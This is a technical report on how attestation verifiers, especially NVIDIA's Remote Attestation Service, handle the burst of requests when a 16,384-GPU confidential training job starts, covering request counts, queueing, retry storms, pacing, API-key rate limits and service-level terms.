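# Verifier capacity and availability when a large confidential training job starts

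## What is checked before a confidential training job can start

Confidential computing is a family of hardware features that keep a computer's operator from reading or altering a program's data while the program runs. Ordinary encryption protects data on a disk or a network, but a processor has to work on decrypted data, which whoever controls an ordinary machine can read from memory. A confidential machine blocks the operator's access to that memory. The data's owner is usually somewhere else and needs a way to confirm that the server is such a machine. Attestation uses signed hardware measurements to prove to another party what hardware and software a machine is running. The verifier is the service or program that checks these measurements and states whether they are acceptable.

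For a single server, the check is a formality at startup. A large AI training job starts on thousands of GPUs at once, and a verifier must approve every server before it receives the keys to the model and the data. The job therefore can't start unless a few verification services are running and can handle the load. How much the job depends on them is determined by which checks each machine has to pass and which of those need an answer from outside the machine.

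### Why a model's owner would train this way

The main asset at stake is the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone with a copy of them can run the model. An owner who rents servers cannot rule out that the host operating system, the hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines) or an administrator will copy the weights. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes this problem in detail. Owners of patient records and other sensitive data face the same risk. The leading AI developers are now an explicit market for confidential computing. On 21 October 2026 NVIDIA launched Confidential Bare Metal, which lets them run sensitive work on dedicated servers in other companies' data centres, as Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026) reported.

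The more common arrangement starts with a confidential VM, a virtual machine whose memory the processor encrypts against the host's operator. According to *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), this requires a processor with Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV, preferably the newer SEV-SNP version, which also protects memory from tampering. NVIDIA's GPUs from the Hopper generation onward extend the protection to the accelerator. In confidential mode, the GPU uses a firewall to block the host, and data is encrypted when it crosses the link between processor and GPU.

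Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, tested that firewall on an H100, a Hopper GPU, by reading the entire 16 MB window of registers that a host normally uses to control the card. With confidential mode on, 99.78% of the reads returned zero. About a thousand fields still returned values, and NVIDIA has not published what those fields mean. Some metadata about commands also crossed the link unencrypted. The protection therefore has small gaps, but nothing in these tests exposed the weights.

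Confidential computing slows training moderately. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) trained a 41-billion-parameter model on one server with eight B200 GPUs. Confidential computing lengthened each training step from 13.95 to 15.8 seconds, about 13%. They attribute the whole difference to encrypted traffic between the GPUs.

These protections help an owner only if the owner can tell they are switched on. A dishonest operator could offer an ordinary virtual machine, leave the GPU's confidential mode off, or load old firmware with a known vulnerability, and the server would look the same over the network. But the operator cannot produce the right signature. NVIDIA fuses a private key into each GPU at manufacture, no software can read it, and the GPU's signed measurements trace back to it. The owner can therefore keep the weights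 and data encrypted and withhold the decryption keys until the measurements are verified.

These guarantees cover only secrecy and integrity, so they do not ensure that a job will start. Gu and colleagues place availability outside the threat model for both the processor and the GPU, and NVIDIA accepts that an infrastructure operator can refuse to schedule a workload or terminate it.

### Who calls the verifier

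*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, provides the standard vocabulary. The Internet Engineering Task Force published it as RFC 9334. The attester is the machine being checked, and it produces evidence, a signed report about itself. The verifier appraises the evidence by checking its signatures, revocation and measurements against a policy. To do this it needs collateral, meaning certificates, revocation status and reference values. The relying party acts on the verifier's result. In a training job it is normally a key broker, the service that releases a secret once attestation has succeeded.

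These parties can exchange messages in two patterns, which differ in whether the machine or the key broker must be able to reach the verifier. In the passport pattern, the machine sends its evidence to the verifier and receives an attestation token, which is the verifier's signed answer, valid for a limited time. The machine then presents the token to the key broker, which can check the signature without calling another service. In the background-check pattern, the machine sends its raw evidence to the key broker, which then calls the verifier.

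With passports, every server in the cluster needs a route to the verifier. With background checks, only the broker needs one, but every request must go through the broker. Birkholz and colleagues also let the machine reuse a passport by caching the verifier's answer and showing it to other relying parties, though those parties then act on older information.

The passport pattern can fail because the verifier is unreachable, the verifier rejects the evidence, or the relying party rejects the verifier's answer. A background check can also fail because the verifier is unreachable, but there the broker is left waiting. A relying party treats a machine as non-compliant by default, so it withholds the keys when the verifier doesn't respond, just as it does when the verifier rejects the evidence.

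Real systems mix the patterns. In NVIDIA's design for confidential containers, the machine sends its evidence to the key broker, which forwards it to an attestation service. That service can pass the evidence on to a vendor's own verifier, such as the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service (NRAS) or Intel Trust Authority. The machine then receives a token, which it presents when it requests a key. One key release can therefore depend on three or four services in a row. In the simplest case, the verifier and the relying party run on the same machine, with no network call between them.

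### One node, from boot to the first training step

A node, here a server whose eight GPUs all belong to a single confidential VM, would be a composite device under RFC 9334. Each component signs its own evidence, and one lead attester, in this case software inside the VM, collects the evidence and sends it on. The number of components depends on the hardware. On Hopper servers, NVIDIA's Protected PCIe mode assigns four switches to the VM along with the eight GPUs, and attestation covers the switches too.

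The first steps do not use a network. Each GPU boots through a chain of small security processors, and the hardware runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed. The host starts the confidential VM, and the host's processor measures the software that the VM loads. The NVIDIA driver inside the VM then opens an encrypted session with the GPU and uses it to derive the keys that protect later traffic between the two.

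Next, software in the VM gathers evidence. The processor signs a report on the VM's measurements, and the signature traces back to a root certificate belonging to Intel or AMD. The GPU's signed report includes a nonce, a fresh random number sent with the request, which prevents an operator from recording a good report, changing the firmware and replaying the old answer. The GPU signs with an attestation key derived from its fused secret and measurements of its firmware, so different firmware yields a different key.

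Appraisal of the GPU evidence comes in two parts, which Gu and colleagues traced for a verifier running inside the VM. The verifier starts with a chain of five certificates that leads from the attestation key up to NVIDIA's root. It discards the root certificate that the driver supplies and substitutes its own copy, so that a compromised driver cannot vouch for a forged chain. It then sends several requests to NVIDIA's OCSP service to ask whether NVIDIA has revoked any of the certificates. (OCSP is the protocol for putting that question to a certificate issuer.)

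This verifier fetches the report itself only after the chain passes. The report contains 64 measurement records and the versions of the driver and the VBIOS, the GPU's boot firmware. For each version, the verifier downloads a Reference Integrity Manifest (RIM), a signed file of the expected measurements. The RIM has its own certificate chain, and according to NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview*, the revocation service also covers the certificate that signed it. The verifier then compares the measurements in the report with the allowed values. If any measurement doesn't match, it determines that the GPU is not in the expected state.

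If every component passes, the software in the VM presents the resulting token to the key broker. The broker fetches the decryption key from its store and sends it to the VM, where the weights and data can then be decrypted inside protected memory.

A GPU in confidential mode must also be set to its ready state before it accepts workloads. NVIDIA warns in its documentation that a successful attestation does not do this automatically, so the user or the cluster's control software has to issue the command. Google Cloud tells its customers to repeat it after every reboot. If the ready state is turned off again, the driver fails to load, and according to NVIDIA the only remedy is to reset the entire virtual machine. The job needs both the key and the ready state, in either order.

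How much of this leaves the node depends on where the verifier runs. The table covers the case where no collateral has been cached.

| Step | Outside service, if the verifier runs on the node | Outside service, if the verifier runs elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Boot and encrypted GPU session | None | None |
| Collecting evidence | None | Verifier or key broker, for the nonce |
| Appraising processor evidence | Processor maker's certificate service | Verifier |
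| GPU certificates and revocation | NVIDIA's OCSP service | Verifier |
| Comparison with RIMs | NVIDIA's RIM service | Verifier, which obtains the RIMs |
| Issuing the token or result | None | Verifier |
| Key release | Key broker | Key broker |
| Ready state | None (a command on the node) | None (a command on the node) |

A node that runs its own verifier still depends on NVIDIA, because it replaces one call to a remote verifier with several smaller calls to the NVIDIA services that the verifier uses. A key broker elsewhere can rely on this local verifier only if the processor's evidence covers the verifier's own software.

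All of these checks happen at startup. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* describes attestation as typically a one-time event that adds no delay once a workload is running. A cluster's demand on the verifier is therefore concentrated at the start of the job.

### Why the slowest node sets the start time

Most large training runs are synchronous. Each GPU works on its share of the batch or the model, and the GPUs then combine their results in a collective operation such as an all-reduce, which sums the results and returns the total to every GPU. No GPU can update the weights until the sum is complete. When the job splits individual layers across GPUs, as Asad and Grunseid did with their 41-billion-parameter model, the GPUs run collective operations at every layer of every step.

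A node cannot decrypt the weights or data until it has its key, so it cannot take part in training, and the other nodes must wait. If node *i* becomes ready at time *t*ᵢ, the first training step can begin no earlier than the largest *t*ᵢ.

Small failure rates add up in a large job. If each node passes its checks on time with probability *p*, independently of the others, all *N* nodes pass on time with probability *p*ᴺ. A job on 16,384 GPUs has 2,048 eight-GPU nodes, so at 99.9% per node, the chance that they all pass on time is only about 13%. Reaching 98% requires 99.999% per node. Retries improve these odds. The independence assumption is crude, because failures at a shared verifier tend to affect many nodes at once. If one node is missing, the other 2,047 sit idle until it passes or the operator reconfigures the job to run without it.

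### How large confidential GPU systems are today

The largest attested configuration in public documentation is NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack in which 72 GPUs, 36 processors and the links between them form one security domain, according to NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions*. VentureBeat called it the first rack-scale platform of its kind after NVIDIA announced it at the CES 2026 trade show. NVIDIA gives a maximum of eight GPUs for the HGX B200 and B300 servers of the preceding Blackwell generation. Some cloud products have lower limits. Google Cloud allows exactly one H100 per node, according to its *Encrypt GPU workload data in use with Confidential GKE Nodes*.

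A job can span many security domains, each with its own attestation, as long as the software encrypts the traffic between them. NVIDIA's confidential-container design leaves that encryption to the application. Speed is probably a bigger obstacle to large jobs than the limits of a single domain. On the B200 system that Asad and Grunseid used, confidential mode blocks GPUDirect RDMA, the feature that lets a network card move data straight into and out of GPU memory. Transfers between servers have to go through the CPUs at both ends instead, and the two did not measure how much this slows them. They expect direct transfers to become possible once GPUs and network cards both support TDISP, a protocol for bringing such devices inside the encrypted boundary.

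Apple's Private Cloud Compute is expanding onto confidential GPUs in Google Cloud, and NVIDIA presents this as adoption at scale, but that system uses already trained models to answer users' requests. None of these announcements and measurements describes an attested training run on thousands of GPUs. The confidential training that Asad and Grunseid timed used eight GPUs, and their timings exclude attestation and VM startup. An estimate of the load that a 16,384-GPU launch would place on a verifier therefore has to start from the sequence for a single node and multiply by the number of nodes.

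## How many requests a 16,384-GPU launch creates

When a 16,384-GPU job starts, its 2,048 nodes all request appraisal at about the same time. This burst recurs whenever the whole job restarts on fresh virtual machines. Its size depends on how many devices in a node sign evidence and how many of their reports fit into one request.

### Which devices sign evidence

A Hopper node with eight GPUs, one confidential VM and four NVLink switches (the chips that carry traffic between the GPUs in a server) sends 13 requests if it sends a separate one for each. A 16,384-GPU cluster has 2,048 such nodes, so it sends 2,048 × 13 = 26,624 requests. NVIDIA's remote service also accepts several devices of one type in a single request. Each node can then send one request for its GPUs, one for its switches and one for the processor's report on the VM, which reduces the total to 2,048 × 3 = 6,144.

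Current documentation supports these counts for Hopper. In the sample run in NVIDIA's *Hopper Multi-GPU (PPCIE) Attestation Example*, the tool finds eight GPUs and four switches. It generates a nonce, collects evidence from all eight GPUs and attests them in one pass, then does the same for the switches with a second nonce. It doesn't cover the processor, so other software has to make the third request. According to the package's PyPI page, the tool finishes by checking that the GPUs and switches are connected in the expected arrangement and putting the GPUs into their ready state, so the operator doesn't have to issue the ready command separately on these servers.

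Hopper switches need checking because, as Nertney and Mandakolathur explain, data in the multi-GPU mode travels between GPUs over NVLink unencrypted, so a compromised switch could read or alter it. Blackwell GPUs encrypt that traffic. According to NVIDIA's *Deploy Confidential Containers*, this puts the switches outside the trusted computing base, the components that must be trustworthy for the protection to hold. The verifier therefore doesn't need evidence from the switches, and a Blackwell node submits nine reports instead of 13. The totals become 18,432 requests with one per device, or 4,096 with one per device type.

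The count of one VM per node is also based on NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms*, which requires all the GPUs on a host to go to a single confidential VM, so an operator can't split a server into eight small VMs. Servers with fewer GPUs would make the burst of requests larger. With one GPU per node, as in Google Cloud's current offering, the same job would need 16,384 VMs and 32,768 requests, and grouping devices by type wouldn't reduce the number of requests.

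Some verifiers can combine even more into one request. Intel (2026) describes a composite workflow that attests a confidential VM and its NVIDIA GPUs together, on both Hopper and Blackwell. On a Blackwell node, this covers everything that needs attesting, so the cluster sends one request per node, or 2,048 in total.

These figures include only appraisals. Each node must also request one or more keys from the key broker, which adds at least 2,048 requests. In some designs, the node must first fetch a nonce from the verifier or the broker.

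### Collateral for the whole fleet and for a single GPU

Appraisal also requires collateral, which can produce more traffic than the evidence does. For each GPU, the verifier needs one RIM for the driver and one for the VBIOS, and NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists the two retrievals as separate items in the attestation result. If the verifier downloads both RIMs separately for every GPU, the launch causes 16,384 × 2 = 32,768 downloads. Hopper switches also have BIOS manifests, and downloading one per switch would add 8,192 more.

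Nearly all of these downloads are duplicates. An IETF wiki page on NVIDIA's RIM service lists identifiers such as NV_GPU_DRIVER_GH100_535.104.05, which contains a product and a driver version but nothing specific to an individual GPU. If all 2,048 nodes run the same driver and VBIOS, the 32,768 GPU downloads return copies of two files. A fleet halfway through an upgrade might need four or five.

One node can safely use a copy that another node downloaded, because NVIDIA signs each RIM and the receiving verifier can check the signature itself. Even without sharing between nodes, a verifier that kept the two files while checking all eight GPUs in its node would cut the total to 4,096 downloads. According to the IETF page, the service's responses lack cache-control headers, which normally tell clients how long they may keep a copy, so whoever builds a cache has to choose that period.

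Revocation status is harder to share. In the certificate chain that Gu and colleagues traced, many GPUs share the certificates of NVIDIA's issuing authorities, but each GPU has its own device identity certificate. The fleet shares the certificates behind the RIMs.

Suppose the verifier queries the revocation status of three certificates in each GPU's chain: the device identity certificate and the two issuing certificates between it and NVIDIA's root. That makes 49,152 queries. In principle, a cache could answer the 32,768 queries about issuing certificates from a handful of stored responses. The other 16,384 each concern a different GPU's identity certificate, so caching a response helps only if the same GPU is appraised again while the response is still valid, for instance after a quick restart.

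Even answers common to many nodes may not be reusable. An OCSP request can include a nonce, separate from the one in the GPU's report, that ties the response to a single query, so two nodes asking about the same issuing certificate need two responses. NVIDIA's local verifier has an option to leave out the OCSP nonce. This makes stored responses usable, but a verifier may then keep accepting a certificate for a while after NVIDIA has revoked it.

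The location of the verifier determines which services receive these requests. One central verifier can download each RIM once and use it for the entire fleet. If 2,048 nodes each run a verifier with an empty cache, they save the central service 6,144 requests but may send NVIDIA's RIM and OCSP services more than 80,000. The downloads are probably the lesser problem, because serving a signed file takes little computation, while the OCSP service has to sign a new response for every query that contains a nonce.

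### How long the queue takes to clear

Let *N* be the number of requests that arrive together and μ the number that the verifier completes per second. If the verifier is never idle while requests are waiting, it answers the last one after

*T* = *N*/μ

seconds. The average request waits about half as long, but the job has to wait for its slowest node, so *T* is the figure that matters. The table uses an assumed rate of 100 requests per second.

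| Hardware and grouping | Requests per node | Total | Time to clear at 100 per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, one per device | 13 | 26,624 | 266 s |
| Blackwell, one per device | 9 | 18,432 | 184 s |
| Hopper, one per device type | 3 | 6,144 | 61 s |
| Blackwell, one per device type | 2 | 4,096 | 41 s |
| Blackwell, one composite request | 1 | 2,048 | 20 s |

The table probably overstates the benefit of grouping requests. A request with evidence from eight GPUs still contains eight reports, each with a signature to verify. Grouping reduces the number of connections and logins, and it helps a customer stay under any limit a service sets on the number of requests. But if the signature checks are the bottleneck, the verifier needs about as long for 6,144 large requests as for 26,624 small ones.

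This wait alone is tolerable. Leaving 16,384 GPUs idle for 61 seconds wastes about 280 GPU-hours, and 266 seconds wastes about 1,210, which is little for a run that lasts weeks. The delay would matter more for a job that restarts every few hours.

Everything here scales with μ, so an operator needs to measure it. Timings of single attestations, such as those in *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026), are not enough. *ENCLAVEX* presents a system for running AI workloads on confidential processors and GPUs. Its baseline test timed ordinary attestation on one server, with a TDX virtual machine and a single H200, a Hopper GPU, from the moment the VM began the attestation until it received the result. Over 100 attestations, the mean was 1.16 seconds, with a standard deviation of 0.03 seconds. The *ENCLAVEX* system also attests the application inside the VM, which added only 0.015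 seconds.

The conditions were favourable. The verifier, an instance of the open-source Trustee, ran on the same host as the VM to keep network delay out of the result, and Intel's collateral was already in a local cache. The processor was a pre-production model whose signature chained to a different Intel root key, so Schambach and colleagues skipped verifying its report. They also skipped the H200 measurements that Trustee did not recognise. Verifying a production node would have to include these checks and cover eight GPUs.

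Even if the 1.16-second figure were realistic, it would not be enough to determine μ. It combines the verifier's time with the time the processor and GPU take to produce their signed reports, which 2,048 nodes can do in parallel. The figure is consistent with a verifier that handles every node at once without slowing down and with one that handles only one attestation at a time from start to finish. In the first case, the whole cluster would finish in little more than a second. In the second, it would need about 40 minutes.

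Under Little's law, a result from queueing theory, the average number of requests in progress equals the completion rate multiplied by the time each request takes. To complete 100 attestations per second at 1.16 seconds each, a system must have about 116 in progress at once. Schambach and colleagues tested one machine attesting repeatedly, so they did not measure how the 1.16 seconds would change with 115 other machines competing for the same verifier.

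A useful load test would raise the arrival rate in steps until response times began to climb. It would need evidence from many different GPUs, because replaying one GPU's report would let the verifier reuse a revocation answer that it would have to fetch separately in a real launch. The test should also run both with empty caches and with full ones at the start.

### Why a launch needs retries

At this scale some requests will fail for trivial reasons, such as a dropped connection. If each node fails with probability *p* = 0.1%, the chance that all *N* = 2,048 succeed at the first attempt is (1 − *p*)ᴺ, the 13% calculated earlier. If 0.1% is instead the failure rate of a single request, the chance is lower, because a node needs all of its requests to succeed. It falls to 0.2% for 6,144 requests and practically zero for 26,624. Avoiding these failures is a better reason to group requests than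 saving time in the queue.

A single retry almost removes the problem if the second attempt fails independently of the first. The probability of failing twice is then one in a million, so the probability that all 2,048 nodes succeed is 99.8%. With 26,624 separate requests, it is about 97%.

An overloaded verifier breaks that assumption: the first attempt fails because too many requests arrived together, and the retries add to them.

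### How retries can overwhelm a verifier

Suppose 6,144 requests reach a verifier that completes 100 per second in order of arrival, and each node times out a request after 30 seconds and immediately resends it. In the first 30 seconds, the verifier answers 3,000 requests. The other 3,144 time out, and the nodes resend them. If the verifier doesn't detect that the nodes have abandoned the old copies, it processes those first, which takes until about second 61. By then the second copies, sent at second 30, have also timed out, and a third set has joined the queue.

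From then on the verifier runs at full capacity but answers no request in time. Without a timeout, it would have served every node in 61 seconds. The collapse happens because the first round leaves more requests unanswered than the verifier can process in one timeout period, which happens whenever *N* is greater than 2μτ, where τ is the timeout. Here the threshold is 6,000 requests, so a somewhat smaller launch would recover, while one with 26,624 requests, far above the threshold, would not.

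Some services avoid long queues by rejecting requests above their limit. This protects the service but doesn't get the nodes through any faster if they all retry at the same time. Suppose a service accepts 100 requests in any one second and refuses the rest, and every refused request returns exactly ten seconds later. Each round lets 100 requests through, and the service is then idle for nine seconds. Clearing 6,144 requests takes 62 rounds, or a little over ten minutes, and the nodes send about 192,000 requests in total.

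Random delay fixes most of this. If the nodes spread their first attempts and retries at random over each ten-second period, the service has work in every second and, without being any faster, can accept about 100 requests per second, or 1,000 per round. Seven rounds are then enough, so the launch takes roughly a minute again, and the nodes send about 22,000 requests in total.

Backoff means waiting longer after each failure, usually by doubling the wait. It reduces the load on a service that needs more time to recover than expected. NVIDIA's attestation software has defaults for the number of retries, the initial and maximum waits, and the request timeout. Operators should compare such settings with the expected time to clear the queue, because a client can run out of retries while the service is still working normally. With waits of 1, 2 and 4 seconds, a node runs out after about seven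 seconds. Six retries with doubling waits last 63 seconds, just enough for the 61-second queue. The 266-second queue requires nine retries.

If the nodes back off without randomness, all waiting 1 second, then 2, then 4, their retries still arrive together. Seven waves would arrive in 63 seconds, and the service that accepts 100 requests per second would let through only 700 of the 6,144 requests. The usual remedy is for each node to pick a random wait between zero and a limit that doubles after every failure. These waits average half the limit, so the nodes need an extra retry or two to cover the same period.

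### Starting the nodes at a controlled pace

The cluster's scheduler, the software that starts the nodes, can prevent a burst by releasing the nodes gradually, whereas retry settings only deal with a burst after it has happened. If requests arrive evenly over *W* seconds, the last answer comes at about the later of *W* and *N*/μ, so spreading the requests out causes almost no delay unless *W* exceeds *N*/μ. For example, spreading 6,144 requests over 61 seconds gets the last node ready about as soon as sending them all in the first second, and the requests hardly have to queue.

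At 100 requests per second, the verifier can handle about 33 Hopper nodes per second if each node makes three requests, or fewer than eight if each makes 13. A cautious operator would use, say, 80% of that capacity. The 6,144 requests would then take 77 seconds instead of 61, but this leaves 20 requests per second for retries. Each request is also answered quickly, so timeouts are much less likely to set off a cascade.

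If no scheduler paces the nodes, each can instead wait a random time of up to 77 seconds before its first request. The average load is the same. More than 100 requests will arrive in some seconds by chance, but the backlog is small and the verifier soon clears it. Differences in boot time spread the requests a little further.

Both methods depend on a reasonable estimate of μ. A schedule built for 100 requests per second fails if the verifier can handle only 50. Requests then arrive at 80 per second, and about 2,300 are waiting by the end of the 77 seconds. The scheduler can guard against this by releasing nodes more slowly when response times rise. Because attestation tokens expire, a slow start also requires each node to request its key as soon as it receives its token. If a node waits for the rest of the cluster first, its token may expire and it would have to join the queue again.

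## NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service

NVIDIA hosts the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service (NRAS) in the cloud for all its customers, so an operator can't measure how many requests it can complete per second or add servers to it, as they could with a verifier they ran themselves. In its introduction to the service, NVIDIA promises that NRAS can support data centres with thousands of GPUs "without performance degradation", but it gives no request rate. Attesting thousands of GPUs over a day is a much lighter load than attesting them all in one minute. An operator planning a 16,384-GPU launch therefore has to judge the service from how it works, how it has changed and what NVIDIA commits to in its contracts.

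### What NRAS receives and checks

According to NVIDIA's *Attest GPU V3*, the reference page for one version of the interface, a request contains a 64-digit hexadecimal nonce, the GPU architecture and a list with one entry per GPU, giving its evidence and certificate. Switches have a separate web address, documented in *Attest Switch V3*, so a Hopper node needs one request for its GPUs and another for its switches.

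According to Yeluri, Yoon and colleagues at Intel and NVIDIA, NRAS then fetches the expected measurements from NVIDIA's RIM service and uses NVIDIA's OCSP service to check whether the certificates behind the GPU's report and the RIMs have been revoked. It compares the report with the expected values and returns a signed token. These are much the same checks that Gu and colleagues traced for a verifier inside the VM, but NVIDIA's servers run them and the node makes a single call.

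NVIDIA's current format for the service's answer defines 31 claims, or named results, for each GPU. Some identify the device and its software versions. Others record whether the nonce matches, whether the report's signature is valid, whether the measurements match and whether secure boot is on.

Two of the claims record whether NRAS could fetch the driver and VBIOS RIMs. If a fetch fails, NRAS has nothing to compare the measurements with, but the GPU may be fine and a later attempt may succeed. If the measurements don't match, every retry will fail until someone fixes the GPU's software. A client that reads these claims can avoid adding pointless retries to a burst of requests.

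NRAS probably reduces the load a launch puts on the RIM service more than the load on the OCSP service. NVIDIA's *Releases* (2025), the service's release history, includes fixes for "regular cache invalidation" in February 2025, so NRAS stores some data between requests. NVIDIA doesn't specify which data, but RIMs are an obvious candidate because a whole fleet needs only a few of them.

NRAS seems to obtain fresh revocation answers rather than reuse cached ones. Intel's sample token for a node with Blackwell GPUs gives the revocation status of three certificate chains per GPU: the GPU's own chain and one for each of its two RIMs. In every case, the nonce in the OCSP response matched the nonce in the query, so the answer was fresh. If NRAS always does this, a 16,384-GPU launch causes at least 16,384 OCSP queries, one for each GPU's identity certificate. Adding NRAS servers alone would not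 help if the OCSP service were the bottleneck.

### One answer for eight GPUs

When a node submits evidence from eight GPUs in one request, NRAS appraises each GPU and writes a device token for it. It labels these tokens gpu-0 to gpu-7, in the order the node listed the evidence. It also writes an overall token with a true-or-false result for the whole request. NVIDIA calls the device tokens detached claims because they accompany the overall token but are not part of it.

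The overall token contains a digest of each device token. A digest is a short fingerprint that changes if the token changes. The key broker verifies the signature on the overall token and reads the result. If its policy also requires a particular driver version, for instance, the broker reads the device tokens, computes their digests and compares them with those in the overall token. A dishonest operator therefore can't replace a faulty GPU's token with one from a healthy GPU.

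The broker checks the signature with NRAS's public keys, which NVIDIA publishes at another address of the same service. The broker can download these keys before the launch, so checking tokens from 2,048 nodes doesn't require 2,048 more calls to NRAS.

If one GPU fails, the overall result is false, and a broker that relies on this result withholds the key from the whole node. This makes little difference to a training job, since all eight GPUs belong to one VM and have to start together anyway. The device tokens show which GPU failed. In early versions of the multi-GPU service, NRAS mislabelled tokens after some failures, for example as gpu3 instead of gpu-3, so software that looked for the expected label would have missed the error. NVIDIA fixed this bug in October 2024.

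Intel's verifier, which can forward GPU evidence to NRAS, accepts at most eight GPUs per request. That is enough for a standard server, but a 72-GPU Vera Rubin rack would need nine requests under the same limit.

### How the service has changed

NVIDIA's release history runs from July 2023 to August 2025. The table lists the changes that affect how NRAS would handle a large launch.

| Date | Release | Change |
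|---|---|---|
| 29 July 2023 | 1.0 | General availability, for H100 GPUs, one per request |
| 7 August 2024 | 1.1.0 | Several GPUs or several switches per request, as early access |
| 27 August 2024 | 2.0 | Move to a more fault-tolerant platform |
| 22 October 2024 | 3.0 | Stable multi-device interface with a more compact encoding of evidence |
| 5 December 2024 | 3.3 | Faster multi-device attestation; stricter treatment of pre-release drivers |
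| 13 January 2025 | 3.4 | Faster multi-device attestation; health endpoint |
| 29 January 2025 | 3.5 | Support for Blackwell; first authorisation checks |
| 6 February 2025 | 3.5.1 | Fixes to cache invalidation |
| 2 April 2025 | 4.0.5 | Interface with more detailed claims |
| 5 August 2025 | 4.0.6 | New format for sending API keys, incompatible with the old one |

During its first year, NRAS would have received 16,384 GPU requests from a 16,384-GPU cluster, one for each GPU. Multi-GPU requests cut this to 2,048, one for every eight GPUs. The early-access release of this feature came without matching changes to NVIDIA's attestation software, so at first only customers who wrote their own client could benefit.

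NVIDIA says the new platform it introduced in August 2024 improved performance and reduced error rates. The lower error rate probably matters more for a synchronous job, but NVIDIA didn't publish the old or new rate. It also gave no figures for its performance work in December 2024 and January 2025. Two rounds of improvements to multi-device attestation within six weeks suggest that requests with several GPUs had been slow.

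The health endpoint returns the status of NRAS and the services it depends on. A scheduler can query it before starting 2,048 nodes and postpone the launch if something is down. But a healthy status doesn't show that NRAS has enough capacity for the burst of attestation requests, because answering one status query takes far less work than appraising thousands of GPUs.

Some of NVIDIA's changes to NRAS could have stopped a launch at any scale. Before December 2024, NRAS accepted pre-release drivers, whose RIM certificates NVIDIA marks as on hold. Since then, it has accepted them only if the client adds a special header to its requests. A cluster with such a driver could therefore have started failing attestation without any change to its machines. The August 2025 release changed how clients send their API keys, and NVIDIA's attestation software supports the new format only from version 2.6.2.

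If every node in a fleet runs the same software, a change like this affects all of them at once, and retries don't help. An operator can catch the problem by attesting just one node shortly before the launch.

### API keys and rate limits

Until August 2025, anyone could call NRAS and the RIM and OCSP services without an account. In an advisory, NVIDIA announced that it would require API keys for all three from 15 August 2025 to improve reliability and security. An API key is a secret string that identifies the customer in each request. The advisory is unclear about whether NVIDIA would reject every request without a key. NVIDIA wrote that keys would be mandatory, but also that it would limit the rate of requests without valid keys, which implies that it would still answer some.

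From January 2025, NRAS checked whether a client was authorised but processed the request whatever the outcome. After the deadline, NVIDIA seems to have slowed keyless requests instead of refusing them. In documentation dated 16 June 2026, ten months after the deadline, Intel still treats the NRAS key as optional for customers of its verifier. Intel warns that without a key, NRAS may throttle requests and its availability isn't guaranteed, and it strongly recommends a key for production.

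NVIDIA gives no numerical limit for customers with or without keys in the advisory, its licence terms or its key-creation instructions, *Authentication Key Generation*. The advisory mentions rate limiting only for requests without valid keys, but this does not guarantee unlimited use for customers who have them.

The effect of a rate limit would also depend on whether NVIDIA counts requests per IP address or per key. If it counts per IP address, it could treat an entire cluster as one client, because data centres often send outgoing traffic through a few shared addresses. If it counts per key, all nodes that use the same key would share one allowance. At a hypothetical limit of 10 requests per second, the 4,096 grouped requests that a Hopper launch sends to NRAS, two per node, would take almost seven minutes. The operator needs the actual limit from NVIDIA before the launch because the pacing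 schedule depends on it.

A single key works for NRAS, RIM and OCSP, and the customer chooses when it expires. Under the advisory, a request with an expired key counts as one without a valid key, so it is subject to the rate limit. An expired key is easy to overlook because a test on one node might still pass, and the limit might take effect only when 2,048 nodes use the key at once.

The message pattern determines which machines need the NRAS API key. In the background-check pattern, only the key broker or its attestation service calls NRAS, so the nodes never need the API key. In the passport pattern, every node calls NRAS and must have the API key before it has passed attestation. The broker therefore can't protect the API key the way it protects the weights, by releasing it only to attested machines. The owner has to supply it another way, such as in the VM's startup files, and the host's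 operator may be able to copy it. A copied API key doesn't decrypt anything, but someone could use it to exhaust the customer's allowance, and the customer would have to revoke it and distribute a new one to the whole cluster.

### Free use and paid use

NVIDIA offers the attestation services free under January 2025 terms that allow only internal testing, development and research, and rule out production use (NVIDIA, 2025). It supplies them as is, without enterprise support or a service level agreement. NVIDIA's general cloud agreement also allows the company to discontinue a free offering at any time (NVIDIA, 2024).

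The current terms, which NVIDIA (2026) last modified in September 2026, require a paid enterprise licence for commercial use. Development remains free, but a customer must buy a licence before offering or distributing a product. NVIDIA's *End-user License Agreement* likewise allows unlicensed users only to develop a confidential computing service, not to sell one. A company might argue that training a model is still development. Even if NVIDIA agreed, the company would have no availability commitment for the run, because the service level agreement applies only to customers with a commercial licence.

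The terms also affect cloud providers that store NVIDIA's collateral for their customers, for instance with Trust Outpost, NVIDIA's caching software for RIM and OCSP data. A provider must promptly tell its customers when NVIDIA revokes something and publish how often it refreshes its cache. It may not prevent customers from using NVIDIA's services directly. A training job on rented servers can therefore fall back on NRAS if the provider's cache fails, as long as its nodes have a network route and a key.

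When a client calls NRAS directly, NVIDIA collects the client's IP address and the certificates that uniquely identify each GPU. It commits to deleting them when it no longer needs them. These data don't reveal the weights or the training data, but NVIDIA could probably work out roughly how many GPUs a customer started, and when, from the burst of requests at launch.

### What 99% availability covers

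NVIDIA's service level agreement, last modified in November 2025, sets a target of 99% availability per calendar month for the attestation services (NVIDIA, 2025). This allows 7.2 hours of downtime in a 30-day month. If the service were down that long, a job launched at a random time would have a 1% chance of starting during an outage.

Actual availability could be worse without breaching the agreement. NVIDIA does not count downtime caused by planned or unplanned maintenance, cyberattacks, or problems with the customer's own network, nor any outage shorter than 15 minutes. At the assumed rate of 100 requests per second, even the largest launch burst clears in less than five minutes, so NRAS could be unavailable for an entire launch without the outage counting.

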